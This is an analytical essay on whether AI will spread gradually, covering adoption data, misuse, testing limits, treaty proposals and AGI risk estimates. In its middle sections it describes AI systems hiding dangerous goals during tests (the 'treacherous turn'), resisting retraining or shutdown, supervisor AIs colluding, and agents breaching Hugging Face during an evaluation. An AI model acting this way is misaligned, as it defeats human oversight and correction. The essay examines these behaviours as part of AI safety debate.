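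Because a general-purpose model can fit into many kinds of work, people can adopt it without waiting for their institutions, and they often do so against company policy. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. One of the group's members, a doctor in the San Francisco area, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly ask language models to check their treatment plans for problems.

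The group also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. Even the boldest hospitals are fairly careful, but a technology's most aggressive users determine how fast it spreads. In July 2025, after an update that the group says nobody had tested, the social network X's built-in chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced graphic abuse for hours. The company briefly withdrew it, and people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

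In the group's own scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories understand the technology and face little regulation. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than the group had expected.

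The AI Futures Project also draws a different lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may mostly reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. This answers only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Even if a car could learn to drive in 20 hours, its developer would still have to show regulators that it was safe, and it takes a long time to measure how often rare accidents happen.

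### When doctors use chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool does not show how much people use it or for what. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

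The 76% and 12% figures give very different impressions of how far AI had entered medical judgment, though they come from different surveys and "clinical decisions" covers more than diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it sensible to use AI for a second opinion, because even an unreliable system can help catch errors. They also expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

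Those safeguards apply to doctors and do not protect a patient who consults a chatbot instead of a doctor, as the AI Futures Project has seen Reddit users advise one another to do. No hospital committee approves the tool for that patient, who has no professional duty to check its answer. On this point the AI Futures Project has the better argument, because the slow pace at which hospitals have bought software is weak evidence of what people do at home.

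### Adoption up to 2026

Both sides cite ChatGPT's early growth. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* describes AI as spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is unfair because Instagram became useful only as other people joined, and Netflix charged a subscription and began with a limited catalogue. They add that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once the most curious people had tried it, since it apparently had only about 200 million users a year later.

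They also report that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing a model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This change in habits did not take decades, because the obstacle was largely that users had to pick the models from a menu, and OpenAI could remove that step with one update.

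More recent surveys show that use has continued to grow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that self-reported use of generative AI in the United States was 62% in May 2026, compared with 40% of adults in August 2024, though the two surveys may have asked different questions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of their business, but their use of AI agents was still at an early stage. An organization can count as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot, so these percentages do not measure how much work has changed.

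The same report estimates that the annual value American consumers got from generative AI, beyond what they paid for it, had reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Because most of the tools are free or nearly free, a measure based on sales would miss much of this benefit. It would also miss the risks of personal use.

The wider economy showed less sign of change. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the writer Derek Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed vulnerable.

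Narayanan's keynote offers an explanation from software engineering, where workers adopted AI early. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and answer for. He estimates that coding was about a third of the work before AI. If so, an AI system that did all the coding instantly would shorten a project by at most a third, and could save less if people then spent longer checking the result.

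Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team measured reliability partly by whether an agent gives consistent results, still works when its surroundings change slightly, and detects its own failures.

An average accuracy of 70% can describe two different kinds of agent. One might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so a company could safely give it the tasks it succeeds on. Another might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. If a job consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and the failures were independent, the second agent would complete the whole job only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between the two.

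In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI spreading through consequential tasks too quickly for regulators to intervene would count against their view. Figures up to 2026 show individuals adopting general-purpose models quickly, but they do not show such a spread across hospitals, courts or airlines. The calm economy does not show which of the two forecasts is right, because the AI Futures Project expects the most important changes to begin inside AI laboratories, where national employment figures would not reveal them.

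### Attackers do not have to wait

Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they acknowledged a limit to their argument. Slow adoption explains why AI affects jobs gradually, but this reasoning does not extend to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without the slow organizational changes that a company needs to make.

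A bank that wants to use an AI agent has to train staff, connect old computer systems and satisfy its lawyers. A thief who wants to use one to break into the bank doesn't have to do any of this. He can also use an agent that fails in 97 attempts out of 100, which the bank would abandon, because three successes may be enough for him.

For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They find the history of software security somewhat reassuring. Programs called fuzzers, which search for flaws by feeding software unusual inputs, have long been able to find weaknesses on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws.

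That history also includes a period when attackers had the advantage. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could give attackers the advantage again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. An attacker may therefore get a new capability within months, but an institution that has to reorganize may need years.

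Slow adoption can be dangerous for defenders. A hospital that takes years to replace a faulty sepsis model may be just as slow to install better protection against cyberattacks. Caution about untested models protects patients, but it can also leave them exposed to attackers who use more capable models.

Biological attacks face different obstacles, because an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. These obstacles could slow an attack even if AI supplied all the necessary information, but analysts cannot predict how long they will last from the history of factories. They have to study laboratories and suppliers to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI. Slow adoption does not justify that preference,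 so it needs a separate argument.

### Which risks the argument covers

Experience with earlier systems is most useful for predicting accidents in organizations that face consequences for their mistakes. Airlines, hospitals and car makers can be sued or lose permission to operate, and outsiders can often trace an injury to its cause. They therefore have reasons to introduce AI gradually, and regulators have established ways to make them do so.

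Social media shows the danger of risks that are harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, are a kind of AI. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on them more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms cause, so companies face milder consequences for mistakes than they would after a car crash. The effects of chatbots on their users' mental health may follow this pattern, because a person can start using a chatbot in minutes and a worsening delusion may have many causes.

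The argument supports a forecast of gradual change in jobs across the economy, but some occupations could still suffer early. The 2025 essay listed translators among the few workers who had seen substantial job losses, but in his 2026 keynote Narayanan said that the number of human translators had stayed more or less stable. If AI's effect so far on one occupation is this hard to establish, nobody should expect a precise forecast for all of them.

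Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. They prefer to compare accidents with civilian AI to those with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself, and countries did not race to build such reactors as they did weapons. The AI Futures Project replies that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, because armed forces depend on models from civilian companies. A government that wants the best military AI may therefore hesitate to restrict those companies.

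Policy based on this argument would also give little protection against accidents during development. Narayanan and Kapoor locate AI's risks mainly in deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation. One could define deployment to include any case in which a developer lets an agent operate software, but deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, before hospitals or courts decide whether to adopt the system, and their caution could not delay it.

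## The case that general AI breaks with that experience

Researchers could expose the faults of Epic's sepsis model because the model had one known task, it behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, hospitals could still correct its failures, and researchers had years to study them. Several writers argue that general AI will remove some or all of these conditions, and that governments relying on experience with narrow systems will therefore feel safer than they are.

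### Testing a system with no fixed job

A test result applies only to cases like those in the test, but nobody can list all the tasks that users will give a general-purpose model. The mix of tasks can also change from month to month.

Suppose a model completes 99% of writing tasks and 50% of bank transfers. On a test made up of 99% writing tasks and 1% transfers, it succeeds about 98.5% of the time. If transfers later make up 40% of what users ask for, and writing tasks the rest, its success rate falls to about 79%, although the model is the same. A task the testers left out has no effect on the score, however much damage a failure would do.

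According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Derek Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products, though he does not specify which restrictions he wants.

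The best objection is that nobody needs to certify a model for every possible use. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property". A hospital that wants a chatbot to summarize discharge notes has given it a fixed job again, and can test it on the hospital's own notes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. A bank that wants an automated agent to approve loans would therefore have to build something narrower.

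Narayanan's team also tests agents on long, messy tasks, such as building an app and submitting it to Apple's App Store. He admits this work is hard to scale, because each gain in capability requires new tests in law, journalism and other fields.

Testing an AI system for each use works when an organization picks the use and checks it. This testing does not protect someone who gives an untested agent access to a bank account. It is also less reliable when an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, because testers have to predict those steps.

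### The weaker chess player's prediction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligent system, meaning one smarter than any person. He thinks this holds even if people know the system's final goal. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions.
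2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system.
4. By definition no person is, so the supposition is false.

The second step is open to challenge, because someone who ran a copy of the system on the same inputs could learn its decisions without being as smart as the system. At most, the proof shows that nobody can work out every decision unaided. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. He also accepts that statistical methods can predict such a system better than chance, and the proof does not establish how much better.

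The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had made a looser version of the claim in 1993. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology met "an opaque wall across the future". Later writers used chess to make his idea more exact. A weak player can predict who will win a game against the chess computer Deep Blue but not which moves Deep Blue will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Yampolskiy points out that Deep Blue's own developers were in the same position.

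Chess ratings put a number on that prediction. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. The calculation requires the results of earlier games but no knowledge of the moves in the next one.

The example assumes a known goal and fixed rules. Deep Blue is trying to checkmate its opponent, and it can make only legal moves. A general system's goal may be much vaguer, such as Yampolskiy's example of "make the world better". Its developers may also have trained it towards one goal and produced another without noticing.

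Outside a game, nobody can list every possible action either. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, call a system "strongly cognitively uncontainable" when it can succeed by means that people could not have recognized in advance. They expect this in subjects that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. They point out that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, though both had the same kind of brain.

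Some predictions are still possible. Well-tested chemistry rules out turning lead into gold by chemical reactions, however clever the chemist. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in a comment on Vinge that we might be able to predict a great deal about the world a superintelligence would produce from the values of the people who build it.

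Bostrom's method works only if the builders give the system their values. If they fail, the chess example becomes alarming, because all we can confidently predict from it is that the stronger player will achieve its goal.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never perfectly safe. The same is true of cars and hospitals, so his result does not by itself separate general AI from earlier technology. Deep Blue's moves were also unpredictable, but they put nobody in danger. The case that general AI is different therefore depends on whether developers can tell what goal a system has and limit what it can do.

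### Good behaviour during tests

Developers who cannot calculate what a system will do have to run it and observe its behavior. They learn little from this if the system can recognize a test and has a reason to behave differently during one.

Bostrom described a scenario he called the "treacherous turn", in which a system has a goal that its developers would reject and can predict that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While the system is weak, cooperating serves its goal best. Once it is strong enough to resist correction, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Its record until then would look the same as that of a system with the right goal.

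Tests provide less evidence of safety if a dangerous system can hide its goal. As an illustration, suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system has a dangerous goal. A safe system always passes their tests, and a dangerous one that cannot hide its goal passes 10% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4% (0.02 divided by 0.82). If a dangerous system could always hide its goal, it would also pass every time, so the chance would stay at 20% however many tests the system passed.

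In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to alignment, the attempt to make a system act as people intend. They argue that developers have to align a system before it can kill or resist them, and that the alignment has to hold after it gains that power, when nobody can have thoroughly tested it under those conditions. Experiments on weaker systems provide evidence about those systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the results will carry over to more powerful ones.

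Companies have also built narrow products that cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. But engineers had written the software for a fixed purpose, and it could not develop a new way to cheat when someone changed the test.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour and note that developers routinely test for it. They also think defenders have several advantages. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones, and security measures outside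 the model can limit the damage if supervision fails.

The AI Futures Project values such controls while AI remains close to human ability. In the group's scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. For more capable systems, it prefers a comparison with the CIA, which presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The group also warns that AIs used to supervise other AIs may share the fault they are meant to detect. In its worst scenario, the American and Chinese governments each rely on AI systems for protection against the other, and those systems make a deal between themselves.

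Evidence from a model's internal workings could distinguish two systems that behave identically, so it matters a great deal how well developers can read those workings. Bostrom's reasoning is a reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone. It does not show that any particular model has a hidden goal, and a developer who treated every passed test as possible deception could never learn anything from testing.

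### Failures that allow a second attempt

Epic could replace its first sepsis model, and regulators could add safeguards after the Flash Crash, because hospitals and markets survived those failures. A loss of control over a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct the failure.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. Engineers cannot physically repair a probe after launch. They can send it new software, but only if its antenna and computer still work. Similarly, a developer can retrain a faulty AI system only while neither the system nor whoever controls its computers prevents it. Aerospace engineers prepare with extreme caution and still lose some probes. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* adds that most science and engineering moves back and forth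 between theory and experiment, so having to succeed on the first try would be unusual.

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* offers the best reply. It argues that if AI improves continuously, it will not go from being a helpful assistant to destroying the world overnight. People will use many systems of intermediate strength and learn from the ones that fail. Society will also have better AI to defend itself and to study how to control the next model. The paper also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares divide events so sharply into before and after that no evidence can count against their view, since they can dismiss any success as belonging to the time before.

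The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but thinks the curve may be dangerously steep. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is dangerous to ski.

Gradual progress therefore helps only if dangerous behaviour appears early, on a scale people can survive, and people respond before the next system arrives. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was survivable, and investigators could study it. A system that concealed its goal until it was powerful might give no such warning.

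### When AI speeds up AI research

The number of useful chances also depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people learn. More than four years passed between the Michigan study of Epic's first model and the first large test of its successor. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, four years would bring forty years of progress at today's rate. By the time a regulator had learned how to test one system, developers might have replaced it many times.

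The AI Futures Project considers this its central disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. AI companies can use their own models immediately, without the delays a hospital would face. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

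Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has bottlenecks too, including the cost of computing power and the need for real-world data. More papers may not bring proportionally more progress either. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas struggled more to break through in fields that published more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and automated researchers could also concentrate too heavily on a popular idea.

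In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan added that "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, covers very different achievements. A company might mean that a model suggested thousands of small design changes and a program kept the ones that worked, a kind of search developers have long had tools for. Or it might mean that its system had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose work improves AI. Narayanan expects early gains mainly in qualities that a computer can check, such as speed. He expects creativity to improve more slowly because nobody knows how to test it well.

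His team has tried to measure the difference. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers have studied but not yet published their results on, so the researchers can judge the agents' work and the agents cannot find the answer online. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That result came from two case studies and may not hold for later models.

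An article in the online magazine Persuasion raises the broader objection that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. This is probably true, but it would protect society only if AI leveled off while people could still control it. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie near human ability, which evolved under conditions unrelated to most modern work.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit. They recommend early warning systems to detect this.

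### Restricting general systems in advance

If testing and learning from failure may not work, the remaining option is to restrict dangerous systems before anyone builds them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes this approach in *Keep the Future Human*. He would permit narrow tools and restrict systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability.

Capability, generality and autonomy are less worrying separately than together. Deep Blue was capable but narrow, and GPT-2 was general but weak. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and capable, but it leaves people to act on its answers. A system with all three properties could pursue a goal across many fields without waiting for anyone's approval. A policy that restricted only such systems would let a hospital keep its sepsis alert and a laboratory build a better tool for designing drugs.

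Treaty proposals often use computing power as the legal boundary. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers, commit governments to avoid an arms race, require tested emergency plans and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the cap. By June 2026, Miotti was explicitly calling for a ban on superintelligence. The subtitle of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) states that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

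Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. This would buy time to work out how to build AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares have published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, because they are not experts in international law. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they accept that some governments might try to cheat. They want strict enforcement, and cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking compliance.

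One advantage of a compute cap is that inspectors can look for large collections of specialized chips. But computing power is only a proxy for the three properties that worry Aguirre. A very large weather-forecasting model might exceed the cap even though it does one harmless job, while a more efficient training method might keep a dangerous system under it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments relied mainly on such limits, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could cause instability.

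Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Koonin argues that people wrongly assume regulating development will be as feasible as regulating use. A government can tell its own hospitals how to use a product, but it cannot decide alone which capabilities exist, since researchers have published the knowledge and companies sell the computing power. Supporters of a treaty could accept this point as a reason for governments to act together, but it also means a ban would depend on agreement among competing countries.

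### Power, trust and the missing milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that growing intelligence leads to a point where people lose control. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they separate capability, which is how well a system solves set tasks, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system, power depends on which accounts, machines and decisions people let the system control, so people can withhold power however capable the system becomes.

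They find both capability and power in a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are forms of power because someone has to give the system the means to do them.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at minor tasks. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this too literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it before anyone let it run a factory. They argue that the same process would weed out the well-known "paperclip maximizer," a hypothetical AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips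 as possible.

This is a good answer to the fear of a system that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a deceptive system would understand what people wanted and do the minor tasks well to gain their trust. Narayanan and Kapoor then have to rely on detecting deception or on continuing to limit what a trusted system can do.

People may also give a system influence without deciding to. The AI Futures Project cites press reports from April 2025 that American officials might have used AI to set tariffs on other countries. Four popular models recommended a formula much like the government's when users asked for one. The government denied using AI this way, and nobody has shown that it did. But a chatbot whose advice officials routinely accept could affect policy without access to government computers.

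*AGI is not a milestone* also contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use soon affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable event will mark the arrival of AGI and that its economic effects will be gradual. They think a company's announcement that it has built AGI would not be a reason for governments or businesses to act.

A treaty that took effect when someone built AGI would therefore be hard to apply, because governments could argue indefinitely about whether anyone had. Caps on computing power avoid this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares still have reason to worry despite the lack of a visible threshold. They fear the point at which a system could successfully resist people, and if nothing marks that point, developers could cross it without knowing.

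The two sides are closer on autonomy than their forecasts suggest. Narayanan said in his keynote that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He wants policy to prevent it. Like Aguirre, he objects to giving general systems high-stakes work without human control. Aguirre would restrict the systems themselves, while Narayanan would let developers build more capable models but would use law and politics to limit what people allow them to do.

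## The case that AGI outcomes are too uncertain to plan for

Aguirre's restrictions on general systems and Narayanan's limits on their use both depend on governments knowing enough about advanced AI to choose a policy before it arrives. Critics give three reasons to doubt that governments can know this much. The first is that AGI is too ill-defined to plan for. The second is that nobody can foresee the world it would create, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen electric power. The third is that estimates of AGI's risks are too weak to justify policy, even if the risks are real. Each reason needs its own evidence, because someone could define AGI precisely and still not know how likely it is to cause a disaster.

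### Planning for something without a definition

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object that intelligence has no clear definition across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale.

Forecasters usually get around this problem by asking about something narrower. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, because the question only covers how well machines will do in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

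The AI Futures Project answers with a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define across species. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human by length but smaller by width, and a hot air balloon might have a negative size by weight. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure, and the group expects some future systems to exceed human intelligence just as clearly.

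This is a good reply about extreme cases, but a law also has to deal with borderline ones. However, a law does not have to mention AGI at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median estimate of the chance of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A government could prepare its hospitals and power grid for such an event without deciding whether the system that caused it was AGI. The lack of a definition is therefore a problem for rules that take effect when AGI arrives, but much less of a problem for planning in general.

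### Too early to prepare

Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people to urgent work in 1925 on controlling airliners that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

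Both analogies mainly imply that preparation will make sense once engineers have a design to work on, so they become weaker as capabilities improve. LeCun's comparison also depends on people being able to make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Engineers improved airliners by studying crashes, which was possible because no crash threatened society as a whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is more limited. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that people at the start of that revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society and planned for it, but had no hope of predicting electricity or computers. They use the comparison to explain why they describe only a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people still control it. They expect to be better able to anticipate what comes after that world once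 it exists.

Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, was more worried about the downsides of planning too early. He argued that the sense of urgency came from extrapolating a trend in which more data and computing power produced better systems, and that this trend could end as costs rose and developers ran out of good text. He accepted that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and compared the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. But governments do plan for a war over Taiwan, so the comparison is a weak reason to wait.

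His stronger point is that attention and money are limited. In 2023, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. O'Shaughnessy complained that this largely excused the companies from dealing with the unreliability of products they were already selling. He also warned that requiring a licence to train advanced models would make it hard for small businesses and open-source developers to compete. These drawbacks are real, but they depend on the policy. Funding a few more safety researchers, for example, would not shut out small businesses.

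The AI Futures Project argues that preparation is worthwhile even if a crisis is 25, 50 or 100 years away. It cites four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and unaffordable housing in large cities. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early efforts to prevent them are less likely to work, but it thinks those efforts still have some value.

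The examples show that delay can do serious harm. They are less helpful for deciding what to do about AGI, because in each case people can name a measure that would have helped, such as building more houses or prescribing fewer antibiotics. With AGI, people disagree about whether a given measure would reduce the danger or increase it.

### Where a probability could come from

The claim about weak estimates became more important in September 2026, when a public argument broke out over the chance of human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

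People who give a probability of "doom" may not be estimating the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use the word to mean literal extinction while others include lesser catastrophes, and that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. People inside an AI company can say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while the public may hear it as they would a 10% chance that a plane will crash.

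Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should not accept a probability just because a forecaster states it. For example, nobody would believe them if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by reasoning from a theory, or by relying on personal judgment, perhaps supported by a record of accurate forecasts.

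A motor insurer estimates risk from past events. Its choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting a price. Political events are harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no exact precedent in 2015, but forecasters could still have treated it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. These reference classes might suggest different probabilities.

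People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main unknowns are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these examples is evidence about either. They accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, but think the problem is far more extreme for human extinction from AI than for any political event.

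Theory can sometimes replace experience in estimating a risk. No asteroid has ended civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture. These estimates are possible because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. Risk from AI also depends on research and on what governments do, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of either. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it would have to match the human brain. Even if they were right, they would not know from this whether people could control the AGI.

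Any theory might also be wrong. Nick Bostrom has written that forecasters should include this possibility in their estimates, and that it often matters more than anything else when a risk is unlikely but severe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is mistaken, which means a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess that chance.

### The 2022 tournament

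Personal judgment is then all that remains, and the estimates vary enormously. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated various dangers and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

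| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's figure was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and the figures of a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100. Such gaps matter greatly if a government weighs costs against benefits by multiplying the harm of an outcome by its probability. With eight billion people at risk, a 1% chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The higher estimate could justify stopping AI development, while the lower one might not. Someone who also counted all the future people who would never be born could use either estimate to justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even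 a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They also made extreme forecasts about the distant future, which nobody would soon prove wrong, but not about the next few years.

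The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They were much closer on the chance of a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

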